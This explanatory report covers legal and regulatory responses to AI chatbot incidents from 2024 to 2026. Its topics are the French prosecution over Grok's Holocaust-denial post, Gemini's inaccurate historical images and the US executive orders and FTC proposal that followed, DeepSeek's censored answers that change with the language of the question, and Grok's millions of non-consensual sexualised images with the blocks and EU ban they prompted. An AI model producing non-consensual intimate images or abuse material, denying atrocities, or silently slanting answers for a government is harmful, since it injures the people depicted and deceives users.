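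The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine alleged offences in its statement of 7 May. Grok's name appears in only one of them.

| Alleged offence | Connection with Grok |
|---|---|
| Denial of crimes against humanity | The prosecutors name Grok as having "facilitated" it |
| Publishing sexual montages or AI-generated sexual content of a person without consent | Added after reports about Grok's images |
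| Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors, and distributing them as an organised group | Partial: the allegations cover both Grok and X's own safeguards |
| Falsifying the operation of a data processing system, as an organised group | None stated; part of the original case about X's algorithm |
| Fraudulently extracting data from such a system, as an organised group | None stated; part of the original case |
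| Running an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as an organised group | None stated |
| Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | None stated; new in May 2026 |
| Processing personal data without proper security | None stated; new in May 2026 |
| Breaching the secrecy of electronic correspondence | None stated; new in May 2026 |

The row on images of minors is mixed because the prosecutors are also looking at how X detects such material, which has nothing to do with what Grok writes or draws. A question-and-answer page on radio station WDEZ's website reports that X replaced a specialised detection tool with its own system in 2025. X's reports about France to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children then fell by 81.4% between June and October.

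"Facilitated" is an odd word for the denial charge because it implies that someone else committed the denial. The wording leaves open whether the main offender is a user, a company or a manager. Newsday reported the allegation as complicity in denial by Grok, which would make the chatbot the main offender, but French criminal law has no way to try a chatbot. The judges may find responsibility for the publication much harder to prove than the publication itself.

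By late August 2026 the judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation. Johanna Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the cybercrime unit, was still calling for them to do so in a book due out on 2 September, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). Publishing a book about an open case helps lawyers who want to argue that the prosecution is personal.

### United States: Gemini's images of the past

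In February 2024, in the same weeks as the row over Modi, users found that Gemini's new image tool often got the race or sex of historical people wrong. When asked for Vikings, popes or America's founders, it produced images of Black, Asian and Native American people, as well as female popes. When asked for a German soldier of 1943, it produced people of colour in uniforms resembling those of the Nazi era. Within days, Google paused the tool's ability to generate images of people.

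The First Amendment protects even deliberate falsehoods about history in most circumstances, so no American authority could have prosecuted Google for generating an image of a Black Viking. But the episode remained a political example. Vice President JD Vance brought it up at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he complained about image generators that made George Washington Black. Trump had already signed an order, in his first week back in office, calling for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

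#### The order on federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its opening section cites the episode without naming Google or Gemini, describing a "major AI model" that "changed the race or sex of historical figures", including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. It also cites a model that would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people and another whose output opposed misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

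Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

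New contracts must include these terms. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke them and did not fix the breach, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. The order lets vendors show compliance by disclosing such things as the system prompt, specifications and test results, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025, asking vendors mainly for documents: an acceptable use policy, descriptions of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers.

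The order places obligations only on developers that sell to the government, and they could, in principle, sell agencies a different version from the one the public uses. It also may not cover pure image generators, the kind of tool that would most obviously repeat the Viking mistake, because it defines a language model by its ability to write natural-language responses.

The rule on neutrality covers much more than the example that introduces it, George Washington's race, which nobody disputes. The order's description of DEI also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about the evidence for these concepts, and politicians disagree about them even more widely. An agency could plausibly use the neutrality principle to reject a model that fairly summarized research on racial discrimination in hiring, while another could use the truthfulness principle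 to reject a model that left that research out. The America.gov chatbot has a similar problem. Its refusals in September 2026 to say whether Biden had won the 2020 election are hard to reconcile with a duty to answer factual questions truthfully.

#### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

The next step went well beyond federal contracts. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain how its law on deception applies to AI models. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) traces the FTC's July 2026 proposal to that order. The FTC had 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, so the proposal was more than three months late.

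The immediate target was a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Trump and the FTC objected that such laws push developers to alter accurate output. Tech Policy Press replies that Colorado's original law, since repealed and replaced, required safeguards against discrimination and did not expressly require anyone to embed an ideology.

The FTC proposes to treat some steering of a model's answers as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the test is whether a company distorts output towards undisclosed aims rather than those that users request or reasonably expect. Complying with a state law would be no defence. But the proposal doesn't require developers to make every answer accurate. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression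 of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the agency accepts that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws even though Congress has not said so.

Gemini's images probably influenced the proposal, but the connection is less direct than in the purchasing order. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a note by the law firm BCLP, quotes the FTC's worry about developers who change factual answers to correct "historical injustices in the facts", which fairly describes what critics thought Google had done. But all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns a company that exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative and the idea of consumers' "reasonable expectations" amorphous.

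A user who asks a plain question and unknowingly gets an answer slanted towards someone's agenda has a legitimate complaint, and the disclosure the proposal calls for is a light remedy. But the FTC would have to decide which answers are slanted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the agency that this would make it an arbiter of accuracy, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the proposal's vagueness would let officials pressure developers informally (EFF, 2026). The second objection seems more serious in practice, because a developer unsure what the rule allows will probably change its model after a phone call from an official, and no court will review the case.

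The public comment period ended on 31 July 2026. Even a final policy statement would only set out how the FTC interprets existing law. A court would still have to agree, and the agency would have to prove deception in each case.

### DeepSeek: answers that change with the language

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app quickly reached the top of Apple's download charts in the United States. Journalists and users soon asked it what happened on Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing. The app replied that the matter was beyond its scope and suggested talking about something else. It answered questions about Taiwan by calling the island an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Sometimes an answer on a sensitive subject began to appear and then vanished, which suggests that a filter was removing the app's output.

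Unlike the Grok and Gemini incidents, these answers were not accidents. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. A frank answer about Tiananmen might have broken those rules.

On 9 February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek's answers about Korean culture and history depended on the language of the question. When asked where kimchi came from, the chatbot said Korea in Korean but China in Chinese. The agency reported a similar difference on the Northeast Project, a Chinese state research programme that treats ancient kingdoms as part of Chinese history, though Koreans regard them as their own. DeepSeek said in Korean that neighbouring countries interpreted the history differently, but in Chinese and English it presented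 the project as a legitimate effort to revitalise China's northeast.

The answers could differ by language without deliberate deception, because Chinese texts about kimchi or the old northeastern kingdoms make different claims from Korean ones, and an AI system is more likely to repeat the claims common in the language of the question. Training to suit Chinese law could strengthen the effect, but an outsider can't separate the two causes from a few answers. A Korean user asking only in Korean would not have noticed the discrepancy, which is probably why it became news only after an intelligence agency publicized it.

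The restrictions rested on other grounds:

- **Italy.** On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. They had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.
- **Taiwan.** The digital ministry barred government agencies from using DeepSeek on 31 January, citing the risk of leaks and of data crossing borders.
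- **Australia.** The government ordered DeepSeek's products off its systems and devices on 4 February as an unacceptable security risk.
- **South Korea.** Several ministries blocked access on their computers in early February. The privacy regulator then had new downloads suspended from 15 February. It later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, including what people typed into the chatbot.
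- **Germany.** In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA, because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without adequate protection.

DeepSeek's answers drew attention to it but were not the legal ground for restricting it. Six days before South Korea suspended new downloads, its intelligence service listed the kimchi answers alongside complaints about excessive data collection. The regulator set no condition about kimchi, and new downloads resumed on 28 April 2025, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy and let users refuse certain transfers.

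New York State came closer to acting on content. When Governor Kathy Hochul banned DeepSeek from state devices on 10 February 2025, she cited concerns about "foreign government surveillance and censorship". But the state was acting as an employer deciding what to allow on its own equipment. Like the Trump administration with its purchasing order, Hochul did not have to show that an offence had been committed, because a government may choose its own software for reasons it could never impose on the public.

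There is little evidence that the privacy grounds were a pretext. Chinese security agencies can reach data stored in China whatever the chatbot writes about Tiananmen, and the Garante had treated OpenAI in much the same way two years earlier. The chatbot's answers more likely led regulators to act sooner. As regulators were deciding which complaint to open first, the answers reminded officials and voters that DeepSeek had to obey Chinese law.

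### Settled facts, disputed emphasis and official versions

France punishes people for contradicting an account of the past, and China requires companies to avoid contradicting one. The French constitutional court's 2016 decision offers a way to distinguish the two that doesn't depend on which government one likes. The man who challenged Article 24 bis argued that it was unequal, because it punished denial of Nazi crimes but not of other crimes against humanity. The article did not cover denial of the Armenian genocide, for example, although the French parliament had recognised that genocide by law in 2001.

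The court found the difference justified. It distinguished crimes established by a French court, or by an international court that France recognises, from those described as such only by a law or another court. A historical event therefore came under this article only after a trial in which the accused could contest the evidence, and a vote in parliament was not enough. Historians may still argue about numbers, motives and how the camps worked. Grok's post was not part of that permitted debate because it contradicted the central fact, using an argument that the camp's records disprove.

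This means that xAI could know in advance which statements the law forbids. The category is small, and the evidence that the statements are false doesn't depend on the French state. Whether denial should be a crime is a separate question. An American court would almost certainly protect the same post, and one can think Grok's answer false and vile while doubting that prosecution is the right response.

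The debate about Gemini's images has tended to treat a plain error and a question of emphasis as the same problem. There is a right answer to what Washington looked like, but not to "draw a doctor", because a developer must decide whether to match the statistics of one country, those of the world or an ideal of variety. Historians make a similar choice when they decide how much space to give slavery in a short biography of Washington. They can use archives to correct a false sentence in that biography, but not to settle how much space each subject should get. When a government contract requires neutrality on such questions, an official has to choose the emphasis, or the developer has to guess what the official would choose.

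An official version of history is easier to recognise by how a chatbot's answers change under questioning than by their content, some of which may be true. DeepSeek's account of the Northeast Project changed with the language of the question, and its answer on Tiananmen disappeared, both for reasons unrelated to evidence. Democratic governments have few legal tools against such answers because their residents are free to read and believe Chinese propaganda. The FTC's proposal is one of the more suitable tools. A company that silently steers answers about Tiananmen to satisfy a government is pursuing an undisclosed aim that few American users would expect, and the FTC could argue this without ruling on any disputed question about race or sex.

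## How did Grok's sexualised images lead to national blocks and a new EU ban?

Grok's posts about Erdogan and about Auschwitz each led to court orders or a criminal investigation in one country. The sexualised images it made around New Year 2026 led to action on three continents within weeks. Three governments blocked the chatbot, several regulators opened cases, and a new EU ban was in force by the end of the year.

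### What the tool allowed

In late December 2025, an X user could reply to somebody's photograph, tag @grok and ask for an altered version, which Grok posted publicly in the same thread. An image model of this kind generates a body from patterns in its training images and joins it to the real face. It cannot show what is under the person's clothes, but the fake image can humiliate them as much as a real one.

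Grok could already make sexual images because xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025. The new feature let users apply that ability to other people's photographs. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates the feature's launch to 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

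For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Nearly all the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. In some threads, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as showing her as a ballerina. Other users then told Grok to put her in a tiny bikini or a sexual pose, and it did.

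### How many images?

Three groups sampled Grok's output, and they did not count the same thing.

| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Images of women that a model classed as sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
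| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group | 20,000 images at random, 29 December to 8 January | Sexual positions or situations, underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

All three relied on AI models to classify the images. The newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand, and Bouchaud checked a hundred. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the CCDH did not look at the prompts. Its total therefore isn't a count of victims, because it includes invented people and perhaps some users who wanted a picture of themselves in a swimsuit. The newspaper's 1.8 million is the safest figure to quote because it is the most conservative, though it leaves out men and children.

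The CCDH estimated that there were 23,338 sexualised images of children by scaling up from 101 images of likely children in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes about age. Bouchaud's smaller figure comes from a stricter check. Google's Gemini classified 2% of his images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and he then reviewed those by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

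The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The CCDH's category is broader, because it includes children in ordinary swimwear, which many criminal codes would not cover. But some of the images were plainly abusive, and X was slow to remove them. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images were still public.

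Other figures from those weeks differ even more. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reported that the detection company Copyleaks estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in December. The CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute. The surge after 31 December and the CCDH's looser definition probably explain most of the gap. All of these counts indicate a large scale. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

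### Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok

Indonesia acted first, on 10 January 2026. Its minister for communication and digital affairs, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and her ministry summoned X to explain itself. The ministry used a 2020 regulation that forbids private online services to carry or facilitate prohibited content and allows the ministry to cut off access without a judge's approval.

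Malaysia followed on 11 January. Earlier that month, its telecoms regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, had sent notices to X and xAI demanding effective safeguards and citing the country's communications law, which makes it an offence to transmit obscene content. It found the replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The objection was fair because Grok published its images straight into a public thread, so a woman's followers might have seen an image of her before she could report it.

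The Philippines blocked Grok in the middle of the month through its cybercrime agency, which was worried mostly about children. It restored access within about a week, after the developer promised to change the image tool.

All three governments blocked Grok but left X running, even though the public images came from Grok's account on X. Internet providers cannot block a single account within X's encrypted traffic, as the Turkish courts had already discovered. They can block Grok's own website, but determined users can get round that with a virtual private network. The blocks probably stopped few images directly, but they put pressure on the company, which could expect more countries to block Grok, or to block X as well.

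#### The terms for coming back

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. The regulator said that X had added preventive and security measures. The regulator also said it would keep monitoring the service and deal firmly with further breaches. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after X sent the ministry a letter listing the steps it had taken against misuse. The ministry described the return as conditional. Officials would keep testing whether the measures worked, and would block Grok again if they found illegal content or breaches of child-protection rules.

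These terms were looser than the nine measures, each with a deadline, that Italy's Garante set for OpenAI in 2023. The announcements in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta set no number of test prompts, tolerable failure rate or schedule for the checks. This makes it hard for a company to prove that it has met the terms and lets a government claim at any time that it hasn't.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Any ministry could commission the same count every month, but it would have to include Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics could still get far more explicit images than on X. In June, four months after the last block ended, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported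 that Wired journalists had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok.com.

### The regulators that opened cases instead

India had acted before any of the three. On 2 January its ministry of electronics and information technology gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images. The ministry had leverage because X could lose "safe harbour", its protection from liability for users' posts, if it neglected its duties as an intermediary. About a week later, Indian officials told reporters that X had admitted shortcomings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

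X might never have had the protection it was threatened with losing, at least for these images, because Grok made them itself. Lawyers had raised the same doubt over Gemini's answer about Modi. The deleted accounts belonged to users who had typed the requests, which fit X's view that those users were to blame. An X spokesperson told TechSpot that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

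#### Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X within two days of Indonesia's block. It acted under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

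The Act soon limited the case because Parliament had written it mainly for services where users share content with each other. Ofcom could investigate X for the images in its threads, but in February it said that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of the way the Act treats chatbots. The most explicit material remained on that standalone service.

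The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, could investigate both X and Grok's own app because data protection law applies to both. On 3 February it opened its own investigations into X's European company and xAI, asking whether they had used people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards. Two weeks later, the Irish data protection authority began a similar inquiry into X under the GDPR. It was the lead authority because X, unlike OpenAI in early 2023, already had its EU base in Dublin.

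IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reported that the British government also brought forward the start date of the part of the Data (Use and Access) Act that makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake without consent. Parliament had already passed that provision, so the scandal changed only when it took effect. The offence applies to the user who typed the prompt, whereas Ofcom can act against the platform.

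#### California and elsewhere

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop or face legal action. He relied on state laws against child sexual abuse material and deepfake pornography, and gave the company five days to show what it was doing. As the regulator in xAI's home state, he could reach the company's staff and documents without a foreign government's help. He did not need a court's approval to send the letter, so its force depended on whether he was prepared to sue.

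Paris prosecutors added the images to their existing criminal investigation into X. Regulators in Brazil, Canada and Hong Kong had also raised concerns or opened inquiries, according to the IAPP's article. By June, SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

### The Commission's case and X's silent risk reports

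The European Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025. On 8 January it ordered X to keep all internal documents about the chatbot until the end of the year, and on 26 January it opened the formal DSA investigation.

The case covers X's general duties to assess and reduce risks, as well as a separate risk report that X may have failed to send the Commission before launching functions with a "critical impact" on the platform. PPC Land lists Article 42 among the rules at stake, alongside Articles 34 and 35. A missing report would be the easiest breach to prove, because it depends mainly on whether X sent one before the launch. X's lawyers could still argue that the functions were not important enough to require it. When it opened the case, the European Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is unusually firm wording for that stage.

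Vergnolle examined the annual risk reports that X had to produce under the same law. She found that none of the three X has published mentioned or assessed Grok. Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems", and X might argue that Grok is neither because it is a separate product from a separate company. Vergnolle reviewed the corporate and technical links between the two and identified three variants of Grok. In her view, Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and X had to assess it either way. This is hard to dispute for the @grok account, which posted inside X in threads started by X's users, and which X could restrict within days when it chose to. The argument is less obvious for Grok's own website.

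The reports also treated child protection mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and keeping minors away from unsuitable material. One of them described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", on the grounds that X had it under control. An assessment focused on whether children might see harmful material on X is likely to miss a tool that creates such material from a child's school photograph.

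The case was still undecided after more than ten months when Vergnolle published her findings on 3 December 2026. She considers it a test of the whole law, because regulators who can't enforce it over images of abused children are unlikely to manage it over disinformation. Her argument has force, but although such images are clearly harmful, the Commission must still show that X's assessment was deficient, with evidence that will hold up in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is already contesting the €120 million fine from the older DSA case, with the support of the US Justice Department.

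### How a law on simplification acquired a ban

In January 2026, members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether existing law allowed it to ban nudification apps outright. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak member, thought it did not and called for a ban on the systems themselves, according to IAPP. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the text through Parliament, later said only that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law", according to Euronews. Lawyers still disagree about whether the law had a gap.

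When the scandal broke, Parliament was already considering a bill to which it could add a ban by amendment, instead of waiting for a new proposal. The Commission had proposed the bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025 to simplify the EU's AI Act and postpone some of its duties. According to Eunews, Parliament announced in mid-January that it would push for a ban. Two committees backed the amendment on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

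Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The law came into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley notes, but gave companies until December to comply with the ban. The same law delayed the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 at the earliest, though members of Parliament who disliked the delays could point to the ban as a gain.

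The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the ban's start date as 2 December 2026, less than eleven months after Indonesia blocked Grok. That is very fast for an EU prohibition.

### What the EU now prohibits

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

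A general image model can produce almost anything if someone tries hard enough, so the law had to avoid banning them all. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in two situations:

- It intends the system to make such material, as an app sold for undressing people does.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

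Grok would come under the second. The recitals, the law's introductory explanations, give examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such images. Providers must also account for people who try to get around them. Forbidding nudification in the terms of service and banning users afterwards would therefore not be enough.

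A "deployer", someone who uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it deliberately to make the material, not by producing it accidentally. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo for fun therefore falls under national criminal law, while the AI Act covers the company that gave him the tool.

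#### What falls outside

The ban on intimate images does not apply if the person depicted has given explicit consent, and a provider whose product is meant for such images needs a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, unidentifiable people, or edits that don't make an existing intimate image more revealing, such as a change of background. Doctors may use AI images of intimate parts for diagnosis and treatment, even in an emergency when the patient can't consent. For child abuse material, defences in national law still apply, for example those that allow police work or testing a system's safeguards.

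The ban's recitals exclude realistic, partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore does not cover an ordinary bikini picture, although "put her in a bikini" was the typical request of January 2026. It would probably cover images with transparent clothing and those that show a sexual act. The three estimates do not separate these kinds of image, so we cannot tell from them what share of the millions the new law would have covered.

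The same difficulty affects images of children. The law borrows its definition from a 2011 directive, which covers sexually explicit conduct and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Many of the CCDH's 101 images may not meet that definition. Such an exclusion is defensible, since a clothes shop needs to show customers how a swimsuit would fit. But a woman whose colleagues shared a fake picture of her in a string bikini would have to rely on privacy or data protection law instead.

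#### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That rule makes sense for a start-up that made an honest mistake in its filter, but it also lowers the maximum fine for the worst offenders if they are small. A nudification app with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business cost. The power to order a product off the market is likely to matter more than the fine against a company of that size.

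Who supervises an AI system depends on who made it and where it runs. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises AI built into very large platforms, including Grok on X. It also supervises systems provided by the same corporate group that developed the underlying general-purpose model, which appears to include Grok's own app. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including small apps built on somebody else's model. In June, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quoted one national regulator saying the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined".

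For AI built into a platform, the recitals make the platform's own DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry". The Commission is therefore supposed to start with the platform's own report, and on Vergnolle's reading, X left Grok out of its reports three times. The AI Office can still investigate directly, so an omission does not give a company immunity. But the ban will work better if the Commission first establishes in the DSA case that X had to assess Grok. The ban can't replace that case, because it applies only to conduct from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the flood of images.

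### The first days of the ban

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep sexualised deepfake apps off their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). It makes sense for regulators to press app stores, because Apple and Google can remove an app for every user at once and have European offices that respond to regulators. Neither company had removed Grok in January, although their own policies prohibit such apps and 28 advocacy groups, including women's groups, had asked them to.

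The ban is harder to enforce against websites. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the owners of such sites are often based offshore, like the company behind Clothoff in the British Virgin Islands, and have little reason to fear EU enforcement.

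Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had warned of this in October in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The 50 include people whose names appeared only in old search results. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time. The study recommends that the EU also impose duties on the search engines, payment companies and web hosts that these sites depend on. It points out that the EU still sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

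Providers do not yet know exactly which safeguards count as "reasonable and adequate". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

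## When does an incident become a dispute between governments?

An incident becomes a dispute between governments when one government acts against a foreign company and the company's home government takes its side by refusing to help foreign investigators, threatening retaliation or supporting the company in court. In most cases so far, the home government took no visible part, which makes them ordinary regulation, however harsh the order. Poland, for instance, sent its complaint about Grok to Brussels and asked nothing of Washington.

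In 2026 the United States took X's side against Britain, France and the EU. Grok's images set off the clash with Britain in January. They were only part of the French case that the United States refused to assist in April, and the EU fine it challenged in September had nothing to do with them.

### Britain: threats against a ban that never came

British ministers were talking about blocking X in the days before Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wrote that the government would fully support Ofcom if it decided to use its blocking powers. Ministers could not order a block themselves, and Ofcom would have had to ask a court for one.

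American politicians reacted before anyone had asked a court to act. Quinn reported in *US congresswoman threatens to 'sanction Britain' if Starmer bans X over deepfakes* that Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, promised a bill to sanction both the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and "Britain as a whole". Her model was the American response to Brazil, where a judge had blocked X in 2024. By her account, Washington had responded with tariffs, visa revocations and sanctions. She blamed the images on the "technical bugs" of a new technology.

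A single member of Congress can't impose sanctions, but Sarah Rogers spoke for the State Department as its under-secretary for public diplomacy. She wrote that Britain was contemplating a "Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images", according to The Independent's *US warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on Musk’s X*. On 13 January she told the broadcaster GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Starmer went ahead. The options reportedly included barring British officials from the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*.

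Rogers argued that Britain had singled out X for its politics, since other AI tools could make similar pictures. She said the government wanted to "curate a public square to suppress political viewpoints it dislikes". She was right about the other tools, but the Online Safety Act clearly covers public threads like those where Grok posted its pictures, so X was the obvious target regardless of what ministers thought of its owner.

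Kendall told Parliament that the issue was violence against women and girls, and that Britain was exercising its "sovereign power and responsibility to uphold the laws of the land", according to the UK government's text of her statement. A few days earlier, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, had raised the images with Vice President Vance in Washington, and said Vance agreed that they were "entirely unacceptable". If Lammy's account of this private meeting is accurate, the two governments agreed about the images but disagreed about whether Britain could punish an American platform over them.

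Later that week Starmer told members of Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with British law. "We're not going to back down," he added, according to AJ Bell's *X acting to comply with UK law, UK PM Starmer tells MPs*. Britain never blocked X, so Washington never had to decide whether to carry out its threat. No one outside government can tell whether the threat worked, because X's changes to Grok that same week removed the main reason for a block. The investigation continued, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

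### France: a refusal to help

To question an unwilling witness in Texas, French investigators have to ask the US Justice Department for help, a process known as mutual legal assistance. In mid-April 2026, shortly before Musk's interview date in Paris, the Wall Street Journal reported that the department had refused several such requests. The refused requests included efforts to compel interviews with Musk and other X executives, according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). The French had described the interviews as voluntary, though they may have wanted American help with more formal questioning.

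The public knows the two-page letter mainly from the newspaper's quotations. American officials wrote that France was trying to draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding" aimed at regulating a social media company's business through prosecution. They also objected that France was using criminal law to control "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment. An official at xAI thanked the department and called the investigation baseless.

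The Paris prosecutors replied that they had no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026). They may indeed not have known about the letter, since the Americans had addressed it to the justice ministry.

The First Amendment argument fits some parts of the French case much better than others. An American court would probably protect Grok's post about Auschwitz and a platform's choice of which opinions to promote, but it would not protect sexual images of children, which are also a crime in the United States. The published quotations from the letter don't address those images. The prosecutors had added Grok to their older case on X's algorithm, which made it easier for American officials to refuse everything because of its most political part.

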